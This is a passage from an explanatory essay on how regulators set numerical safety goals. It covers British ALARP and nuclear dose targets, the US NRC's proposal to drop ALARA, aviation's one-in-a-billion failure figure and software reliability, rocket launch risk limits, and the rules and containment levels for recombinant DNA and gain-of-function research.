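HSE then multiplies this by a disproportion factor. It uses 10 because the explosion would be so serious, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

The answer depends heavily on the estimates, and HSE warns that some of them may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose a measure costs £200,000, about twice the ceiling. If the explosion is three times as likely as the analyst thinks, the ceiling rises to £280,000 and the company should pay. HSE would therefore not regard the original calculation as a compelling reason to refuse.

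There is also no formula for the factor. No court has set one, and HSE wrote in its 1992 revision that neither regulators nor companies wanted one, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. HSE's view is that the factor should rise with the risk, but it acknowledges in guidance for its inspectors that no authoritative case law supports this.

Under the same guidance, a company cannot skip a measure because it lacks the money, since HSE wants competitors to face the same standard. But it can argue that its plant is old. If the chemical plant had only five years left to run, the benefit would drop to about £1,900 and the ceiling to about £19,000. Two plants can therefore both comply with the law even though one is considerably more dangerous.

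In most cases nobody does this arithmetic. Inspectors compare a company's precautions with "relevant good practice", meaning measures that HSE already recognises as satisfying the law. This saves much work on everyday hazards such as ladders and solvents, but it also means that what the duty requires can change whenever ideas of good practice change.

### The nuclear regulator's pairs of numbers

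The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which began as a division of HSE, turns the boundaries of the framework into numbers that its inspectors can use. The economist John Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce, describes how this works. ONR has nine targets, and each consists of a basic safety level, which corresponds to the edge of the unacceptable region, and a basic safety objective, which corresponds to the edge of the broadly acceptable one. Three of the nine show the range:

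| Target | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to a radiation worker in normal operation | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a person off site in normal operation | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, at once or later | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

A new plant should at least meet every level. If an existing plant exceeds one, ONR will consider shutting it down. The operator can keep it running only by showing that no quick remedy is reasonably practicable and that there is a clear plan to reduce the risk. Once a plant reaches the objective, ONR's inspectors stop spending time on whether the risk should be reduced further, but the operator must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable.

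The dose figures come from a standard model in which every millisievert (mSv), a unit of radiation dose, adds 1 in 20,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The model has no safe threshold. The legal limit for workers then matches HSE's boundary for them:

20 × 1/20,000 = 1/1,000 per year

The objective for the public matches the boundary of the broadly acceptable region:

0.02 × 1/20,000 = 1/1,000,000 per year

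The target for large accidents comes instead from a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where HSE studied the refineries and chemical stores in the 1970s and 1980s. After safety improvements, ministers judged the risk to local people just tolerable. HSE later generalised from this decision, and now treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

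For nuclear power, HSE chose an accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, most of them from cancer years afterwards. In 1988 it suggested that one such accident in 10,000 years, across a whole national programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had concluded that a limit for the whole programme was impractical, because the government would approve stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. It decided to limit the risk from each plant instead. Ten sites that exactly met ONR's present level of 1 in 100,000 would together reach the 1988 figure. The pair of numbers doesn't prevent the national total from rising as companies build on more sites, but the level directly restricts the chance of a disaster, which the American health objectives do not.

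### Does the duty ever end?

Fingleton's taskforce had to find ways to build nuclear projects faster and at lower cost without compromising safety. It reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build them. It partly blamed the way companies and regulators applied the ALARP duty, which it said sometimes worked as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower risks for negligible benefit.

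The clearest evidence comes from the dose objectives, which the regulator lowered in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger from radiation had hardly changed. Companies that had reduced doses voluntarily had in effect tightened the standard for themselves. Inspectors are only supposed to use ONR's objectives to decide when to stop, but Fingleton found that both sides treated them as targets.

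Standards of good practice can rise in the same way, as each new plant becomes the model for the next. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls it a fallacy that the duty means continually raising standards. A precaution does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it, and HSE should accept weaker controls if a hazard turns out to be less serious than people thought. But HSE's 1992 text describes regulators setting new benchmarks, each better than the last, to reduce risk as technology allows, and an inspector could cite it to justify asking for more precautions.

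Two of the taskforce's cases concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for approval in Britain. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited as good practice a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the dispute had taken considerable time and money.

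The other case involved expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters lowered a neighbour's yearly risk by 1 in 200 million. HSE's 2003 figures double the value of a death when the cause is cancer. For 1,000 neighbours, the benefit in normal operation would be

1,000 × 1/200,000,000 × £2.67 million = about £13 per year

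Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the law would hardly have required the company to spend more than £130 a year, so the cost test would have ruled out the filters if anyone had applied it. Fingleton found that nuclear companies routinely calculate risks but seldom weigh them against costs, and often give in to an inspector because they expect an argument to take more effort than the extra work. Those that argue can win. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility.

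These cases are good evidence of waste on particular projects, but they don't show how much of the high cost of British reactors comes from the ALARP duty. The taskforce also took the merits of nuclear power as given. It did not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, and this makes the case studies difficult for outsiders to check.

Fingleton also objects that the public dose objective is less than a hundredth of the 2.7 mSv that the average person in Britain receives each year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. This is a much weaker argument than the cost of the filters, because removing a small dose is worth doing if it costs almost nothing, however much radiation people get from elsewhere.

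### The British government's response

The taskforce recommended that ministers rather than regulators define what risk is tolerable from nuclear power. Regulators would then presume that any risk in the broadly acceptable region satisfied the duty, unless there were strong reasons not to. The taskforce also wanted to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportionality. In HSE's explosion example, that could lower the spending ceiling from £93,000 to nearer £9,300.

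The law on this point was already uncertain. In 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. The lawyer Lloyd Nail pointed out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) that a change would affect employers well beyond the nuclear industry, because the same test applies to them.

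The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed plan in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) is more cautious about the gross disproportion test. The taskforce wanted to drop the test, but the government promised to define it in legislation. It planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of 2026. An independent panel was to report by June on how the nuclear industry should interpret the tolerability framework, and regulators were to publish revised guidance in December.

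The panel's task was awkward because the government called the 0.02 mSv objective "overly conservative" but said it would not revise the tolerability framework, the legal dose limits or the standard model of radiation risk. The 0.02 figure follows from that model and HSE's boundary of 1 in a million. ONR can therefore raise the objective only if it stops deriving it this way, or treats a higher risk as broadly acceptable for people who live near nuclear sites. International guidance recommends planning for no more than 0.3 mSv from a single source. That dose is well within the legal limit, but it implies a risk of about 1 in 67,000 a year, 15 times HSE's boundary.

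### The American proposal to drop the duty

Radiation regulators in many countries use a similar rule, "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. In the United States, hospitals and universities that use radioactive materials must follow it, as must nuclear plants. They must obey fixed dose limits and keep doses as far below them as reasonable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish the ALARA requirement but keep the limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specified precautions become stricter as a worker's potential dose nears the limit.

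The proposal followed a 2025 order from President Trump, who wants to quadruple nuclear energy production and told the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". He expected little change at existing large plants but thought companies designing smaller reactors could move faster if they knew exactly what the NRC required. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, complained that ALARA had made regulation a "moving target", much as Fingleton had complained of a ratchet.

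Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that ALARA already allows trade-offs with cost, and that the NRC should improve it. Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to keep the principle and clarify what "reasonable" means, but was open to being persuaded that the new approach would work as well.

The most serious objection to giving up ALARA is that the remaining limit would be high. American radiation workers may receive 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, two and a half times the British limit. On the standard model, each year at that dose carries a 1 in 400 chance of fatal cancer. The NRC once considered adopting a lower international limit but decided against it, partly because workers' actual doses were already lower. ALARA was in force at the time and had helped keep those doses low. Kathryn Higley, president of the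 National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, said the United States might need to adopt the international limit if it gave up ALARA.

The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. That gives companies a reason to protect their workers, but less reason to reduce the radiation that reaches people living nearby. For these neighbours, the NRC also proposed to relax a standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year (0.1 to 0.25 mSv). The dose is calculated for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary, and the NRC argues that real people live further away and would receive much less.

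In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months. It was still preparing to do so in late August, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on the plan in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

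## From an accident rate to design requirements in aviation

Nuclear regulators mostly set targets for a whole reactor or site. Aviation regulators divide a tolerable accident rate among the possible failures of an aircraft, so that an engineer designing an autopilot has a number to meet. The best known number is for large airliners, on which any system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

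### The derivation of one in a billion

British regulators did the underlying arithmetic for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they began with a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, such as the flight controls and electrical power:

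1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

This was the allowance for all catastrophic system failures together. To check it, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators considered somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud, and gave each an equal share:

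1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The starting accident rate is uncertain. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) begins with about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. By that account, systems caused four accidents per ten million hours, so the objective of one per ten million hours required a large improvement, whereas by the FAA's account it only kept the risk at its existing level. The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was also an assumption. If an airliner had 300, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be three times the allowance.

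A limit of one failure in a billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds, because fleets fly so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies about 100 million flight hours. If all 100 failure conditions were at their limits, the same fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures.

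The FAA denies that its figures are accident-rate goals. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them, and with its other rules, have been acceptably safe in service. That record is now a better reason to trust the figures than their original derivation.

### Severity and permitted probability

Regulators allow less serious failures to happen more often. When the FAA first adopted the billion-hour figure, in the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), it sorted aircraft functions into three classes: non-essential, essential and critical. European regulators also kept a "hazardous" class just below catastrophic, which the FAA added to its own regulation in August 2024. The FAA now uses this scale:

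| Severity | Typical effects | Permitted likelihood | Upper figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people killed or seriously hurt | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
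| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulation states its requirements in words, and the numbers appear only in guidance, so a manufacturer may show compliance in another way. Meeting the number may not be enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Because data can be imprecise, the FAA can accept a calculated frequency up to three times the guidance figure for hazardous and catastrophic failures, and sometimes more.

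A separate rule guards against optimistic calculations. With a few exceptions, such as physically implausible failures, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Two generators that share a fuel tank, like those at the chemical store, would break this rule, and nobody would need to estimate how often the fuel is bad to show it.

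Some failures stay hidden until somebody looks for them, and for these the permitted probability helps to set the maintenance schedule. Take an invented aircraft whose main system fails once in a million hours. Its backup fails once in 100,000 hours, and nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 100 flight hours. Just before a test, the chance that the backup has already failed is

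1/100,000 × 100 = 1/1,000

and the chance of then losing the main system in the next hour as well is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

If the airline tested the backup only every 1,000 hours, the risk just before a test would be ten times higher. The FAA expects manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical. For those that remain, it accepts a design that keeps the first of these two products at or below 1 in 1,000. The FAA can make the necessary checks a condition of the aircraft's approval.

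The method doesn't cover everything that can destroy an aircraft. The FAA leaves out sabotage, as the NRC did, and considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response isn't too demanding, an analyst may assume that the pilots respond correctly. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for equipment such as emergency lighting, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

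### Why software has no failure rate

Records of similar pumps give an idea of how often a pump will wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software fails because of faults present from the start, not because of wear. A fault causes a failure when the program receives an input that triggers it. Running the same program on a second computer doesn't protect against this, because the second copy has the same fault.

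Engineers can find design errors in simple equipment by testing everything it does. Complex software has too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts "development assurance", a set of planned activities to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The usual standard is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an industry standards body. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how the standard's five levels follow the severity scale, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software with no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for this work, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

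The testing requirements, for example, become stricter from Level C to Level A. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At Level C the tests must execute every instruction, so one test that sets off the alarm is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At Level A the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up.

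None of this gives the software a failure probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes RTCA's warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". A safety analyst therefore calculates how often the hardware will fail, but checks that the software's developers met the objectives for its level.

These are procedural goals, so meeting them does not show that the software is as reliable as required. The permitted probability of a catastrophic failure is 100 times lower than that of a hazardous one, yet Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. Some objectives are also stricter at Level A, but nobody has shown that the additional work makes software 100 times more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that after two decades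 there was still little hard evidence that such prescribed development practices improve the chances of success.

### The rule of three

Regulators rely on development rules because testing cannot demonstrate a rate of one in a billion. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much testing that would take. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, its probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can claim only that the risk of death is below about 1 in 100.

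The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This drops to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. By the same rule, the owner of the chemical store needed 1,500 test starts to show a failure rate below 1 in 500.

To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. One computer running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 computers would need about 340. A single failure would restart the count, and Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to the software normally would too. Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that the first failure would take 114 years on average to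 appear, even with 10,000 copies on test.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If all someone knows about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. They would therefore have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

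Engineers have tried several ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures increased less than fourfold with nearly 12 times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find.

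Another approach is to have separate teams write different versions of a program and let the versions vote. This would make the system extremely reliable if the versions failed independently, but an input that confuses one team often confuses another. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment in which several versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the same data estimated that three voting versions would be five to nine times more reliable than one, a worthwhile gain but far too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

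Regulators disagree about how much to rely on such diversity. At one meeting, Europe's aviation regulator would not accept development assurance and quality checks as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all the flight controls. In 2022 it was still trying to settle its differences with the FAA.

Faster computers have helped by making long simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but note that the result depends on whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct.

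Both sides agree that testing cannot establish a one-in-a-billion failure probability for complex software before it enters service, but they disagree about whether software should have a failure probability at all. Daniels and Tudor point out that a program that mishandles 29 February could run perfectly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020. They conclude that the statistics create false confidence and that developers should concentrate on showing that the software is correct.

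Littlewood and Strigini reply to such critics that uncertainty about software doesn't disappear when people stop expressing it as a probability. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, a government can refuse to allow the system, or openly accept a less demanding requirement at first. Their argument is stronger here. The leap-year example is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from test hours, but a regulator that approves an aircraft has judged its software reliable enough. Without a number, outsiders have little chance of learning how reliable the regulator thinks the software is.

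### From aircraft to countries

On the Concorde estimate, the design of aircraft systems accounted for only a tenth of severe accidents. The rest depend largely on how people fly, maintain and direct aircraft, and on how well governments supervise them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore requires each member state to run a state safety programme. This is the set of laws, policies and activities through which a government manages aviation safety. It has four parts:

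- policy, objectives and resources
- the management of risks
- surveillance of companies and measurement of safety
- the promotion of safety

Until November 2026, each state also had to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its programme to achieve, but ICAO did not prescribe the level. ICAO's explanatory note, in *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), was nearly circular. A state could achieve an acceptable level by maintaining its safety programme and having indicators and targets that showed it was managing safety effectively. A government could follow this advice without ever deciding how many accidents were acceptable.

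An ICAO expert panel found that states interpreted the requirement inconsistently, and proposed dropping it. ICAO's governing council agreed in June 2025 and replaced the requirement with more basic ones because states had difficulty setting a level, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). The new rules have applied since 26 November 2026.

States must now choose safety performance indicators, with targets "where appropriate". An indicator might be the number of times a year two aircraft come dangerously close on a runway, and a target would be the number the state intends to reach by a certain date. States must also adopt safety objectives, which ICAO had only recommended.

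The new requirement is easier to meet and check, but it is weaker in one respect, because a state can comply by measuring its safety without saying what level would be acceptable. ICAO's standards are also only conditionally binding. A government that does not follow one must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO describes the timeliness of these notices as "not entirely satisfactory". ICAO also audits how well states oversee aviation.

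### The American 80 percent goal

The United States had already tried a national target with a number and a deadline. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing 340 people in total. A White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore recommended in February 1997 that the government and industry cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years.

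The FAA and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to work towards the goal. Its members studied past accidents for common causes, such as crews flying a working aircraft into the ground, and chose the measures they expected to prevent the most deaths. Airlines adopted many of these measures voluntarily.

By 2007 the fatal accident rate for US airlines had fallen by more than half, but not by 80 percent. The safety team calculated that a different measure, "fatality risk", fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. This measure gives more weight to an accident that kills everyone on board than to one that kills a single passenger. It is reasonable, and arguably better for passengers, but the original goal did not use it.

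Accident rates are also a noisy way to judge success when accidents are rare. Suppose a country reduces its average from five fatal accidents a year to one, an 80 percent cut. It would still have two or more by chance in about one year out of four. Averaging over several years reduces the noise but delays the answer.

The goal probably helped, since it gave companies and regulators a common deadline and a reason to share data. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement it caused, because flying was also becoming safer in other countries without such a target. US carriers later went almost 16 years without a major passenger crash, until 67 people died in a collision over Washington in January 2025. Nobody faced a legal penalty for missing the 80 percent goal, and it would have been hard to decide whom to penalize.

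### Binding limits for rocket launches

For commercial space launches, the FAA does put numerical risk limits into law. Under the regulation it issued in 2020, a company must show that its launch meets these limits before it can get a licence, unless the FAA grants a waiver. The main limit for the general public covers societal risk and allows an average of at most 1 casualty (a death or serious injury) per 10,000 launches. Another covers individual risk and limits the risk to any one member of the public to 1 in a million per launch. Looser limits apply to people working at neighbouring launch sites.

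A company calculates the first figure by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the number of casualties it would cause, and adding up the results. Take an invented rocket with a 1 in 20 chance of failing in flight. If the debris would cause an average of one casualty in every 500 failures, the expected number of casualties per launch is

1/20 × 1/500 = 1/10,000

The rocket just meets the limit, although it is far too unreliable to be an airliner. Its operator can comply by launching over the ocean, keeping people out of the danger area and destroying the rocket if it goes off course. An airliner has people on board and regularly flies over cities, so its designers have to make failure itself extremely rare.

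This difference also makes the launch limit easier to check. By the rule of three, 60 successful flights in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that a rocket fails less than once in 20 launches. The number of people that debris might hit still comes from a model, but the company doesn't have to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

The limits don't cover the people on board. Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating their safety until 2028, to give the new industry time to develop, and passengers must instead give informed consent to the risk. The limits also apply to each launch separately, so they don't cap the total risk per year. Two hundred launches a year that each just met the main limit would cause an average of one public casualty every 50 years, and 2,000 would cause an average of one every five years.

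## Goals written as procedures in biotechnology

Aviation regulators rely on prescribed development steps for software because nobody can calculate how often it will fail. In the early 1970s, biologists faced the same difficulty with a whole technology, recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. They had no accident record from which to estimate the danger, so they wrote rules for how to do the work and set no figure for how safe it had to be.

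### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some experiments. One worry was that a common gut bacterium carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus might escape and spread. Scientists from many countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

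The Asilomar Conference urged caution in its summary statement because little was known about the risks of recombinant DNA research. It recommended that most of the work go ahead behind suitable barriers, which would be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved. It also asked scientists to match the containment to the estimated risk, although it expected the estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first".

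The participants sorted experiments into four classes, from minimal to high risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature was usually minimal risk. DNA from mammals and birds required moderate-risk precautions because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, while DNA from cold-blooded animals was generally low risk. They considered some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of organisms that could make harmful products.

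The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They replaced the Asilomar recommendations and were stricter, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines also banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment for the time being.

The guidelines combined physical barriers with biological ones, meaning bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. For one grade of weakened bacteria, NIH did set a numerical limit, allowing the foreign DNA to survive in no more than one in 100 million cells under test conditions meant to represent the natural environment. By the rule of three, a test of 300 million cells would demonstrate this if the DNA survived in none of them, and a millilitre of dense culture contains more cells than that. A biologist could therefore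 demonstrate in days a failure rate that an aircraft manufacturer could not demonstrate in a lifetime of testing.

The standard was less reassuring for large cultures. A ten-litre culture with a billion cells per millilitre contains 10 trillion cells, so even bacteria that met the standard might leave 100,000 survivors after a spill. The test's reliability also depended on how closely conditions in a flask matched those in a sewer or a human gut, and the Asilomar participants had admitted that they knew little about how laboratory strains survived elsewhere.

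### How an experiment gets its containment level

Under the current version of the guidelines, dated April 2024, a researcher starts with the organism's risk group. Group 1 organisms do not make healthy adults ill. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious, and group 3 organisms cause serious disease that doctors may be able to prevent or treat. For group 4, such as the Ebola virus, there is usually no prevention or treatment. The researcher then considers what the experiment will do to the organism and chooses one of four containment levels:

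| Level | Typical use | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms with little known danger | Open benches, basic hygiene, trained staff |
| 2 | Moderate hazards | Restricted access during work, safety cabinets for anything that makes a spray or mist |
| 3 | Serious disease that can spread through the air | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, all open handling in safety cabinets |
| 4 | Life-threatening disease, usually without treatment | An isolated area, sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, a shower on leaving, filtered exhaust air |

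The group and the level often have the same number, but they measure different things. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis belongs to group 3. A technician may handle a patient's sample at level 2 if the work creates no airborne droplets, but growing the bacterium requires level 3.

Genetic changes can also raise or lower the containment level an experiment requires. A researcher who wants to put a piece of DNA copied from the Ebola virus into a harmless bacterium can work at level 2 if they can show that the piece is permanently defective. Otherwise, they must work at level 4. This default puts the burden of proof on the person who wants weaker precautions, and is a sensible way to deal with ignorance. It is also much more permissive than the position of the Asilomar participants in 1975, who wanted nobody to clone DNA from such organisms. NIH relaxed many of its requirements as experience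 accumulated, whereas British nuclear standards tended to become stricter.

The wording is less cautious for the lowest level. NIH's *Biosafety Level 1 (BL1)* (2024) describes this level as suitable for agents of "unknown or minimal potential hazard". Read literally, this would give an organism of unknown hazard the weakest containment. Researchers are not supposed to read it that way, since an organism does not belong in group 1 just because it is missing from the lists for groups 2 to 4.

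The risk also determines who must approve the experiment. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists the few kinds of experiment that need permission from both NIH and the institution's own biosafety committee. One is giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors use against it. The committee alone approves most other experiments that need permission in advance, and many low-risk ones are exempt. Universities largely oversee their own experiments, though each committee must include at least two outsiders.

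### Three ways to make the procedures law

The 1976 guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but the guidelines were still not law. A company that used its own money could ignore them unless a local government made them compulsory, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977 for everyone in the city.

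When companies began to develop products, the White House decided that existing laws were mostly adequate. Its 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Agriculture looks for risks to crops, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides and some microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration covers food and medicines and charges companies fees for drug reviews. All three can review maize that makes its own insecticide.

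The advantage is that each agency knows its kind of product, but the old statutes may not cover a new organism. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant lawn grass, because it could regulate the grass only as a potential plant pest and the developer had not used DNA from one. Using such DNA would not have changed the risk to neighbouring fields.

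Australia took the opposite approach in its Gene Technology Act 2000, whose single stated object is to protect people's health and safety and the environment by identifying and managing the risks of gene technology. The Act created one official, the Gene Technology Regulator. Regardless of who pays for the research, the Act prohibits work with genetically modified organisms unless the work falls into a permitted category. Low-risk laboratory work needs a committee's assessment and suitable premises. Riskier work needs a licence, which the regulator may issue only if satisfied that the risks can be managed.

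The stated object of the Australian Act is hardly more precise than "adequate protection" in American nuclear law. It is useful because it sets the question one official must decide for every modified organism, including kinds Parliament didn't foresee, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The Act doesn't cover unmodified pathogens, however dangerous they are.

Britain treats the problem mainly as one of workplace safety. Anyone who works with genetically modified organisms in a laboratory must assess the risk and use the assessment to place the work in one of four classes. They must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of the premises before even the safest work begins, and they need its consent for work in the two most dangerous classes. The same HSE inspectors also cover work with dangerous natural pathogens, in both private and public laboratories.

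Britain brought more of this work together after foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, broke out near two laboratories at Pirbright in Surrey in August 2007. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably escaped through old, leaking drains. The government department that licensed and inspected the laboratories was also a major customer for their research. A review by Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chair of HSE's governing commission, recommended a single regulatory framework with HSE in charge of inspection. Moving inspection to HSE removed the conflict of interest, but an independent inspector would still have needed to check the drains to find the leak.

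The Australian and British designs are clearly better than the American one on coverage, since how infectious a virus is doesn't depend on who paid for the experiment. One set of American rules, the Select Agent Regulations, does apply to everyone. It governs the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, but a researcher can create something dangerous that is not on the list.

### Nobody in charge of the laboratories

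The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly examined the effects of dividing responsibility. The number of level 3 and level 4 laboratories grew quickly after somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. GAO reported in 2007 that none of the 12 federal agencies it surveyed was responsible for tracking how many there were. In 2009 it recommended that the government choose a single body to assess how many laboratories the country needed and what risk they posed together. As with rocket launches, rules that apply to each laboratory separately do not limit the total risk.

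By 2013 the government had still not put anybody in charge. GAO also found no national standards for designing, building, commissioning and operating these laboratories. Federal guidance was respected, but much of it was voluntary. In one of GAO's examples, lightning cut the power to a new level 4 building at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta in 2007, and the backup generators did not come on. Construction workers had earlier cut a grounding cable outside. Nobody was in danger, because the building was not yet handling live pathogens, but a manual about gloves and safety cabinets would not have exposed the fault.

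### New rules for risky pathogen research

The US government has since rewritten its rules for the most controversial experiments, known as gain-of-function research, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Scientists may run these experiments to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, but the altered pathogen could cause one itself if it escaped.

A 2024 policy would have required extra review for such work. President Trump replaced that approach with an executive order in May 2025, just before the policy was due to take effect. NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and then suspended existing projects. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), did not appear until July 2026.

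The new policy bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or have a substantial risk of achieving it:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
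- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The ban covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. It does not cover purely computational work, even the design of new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

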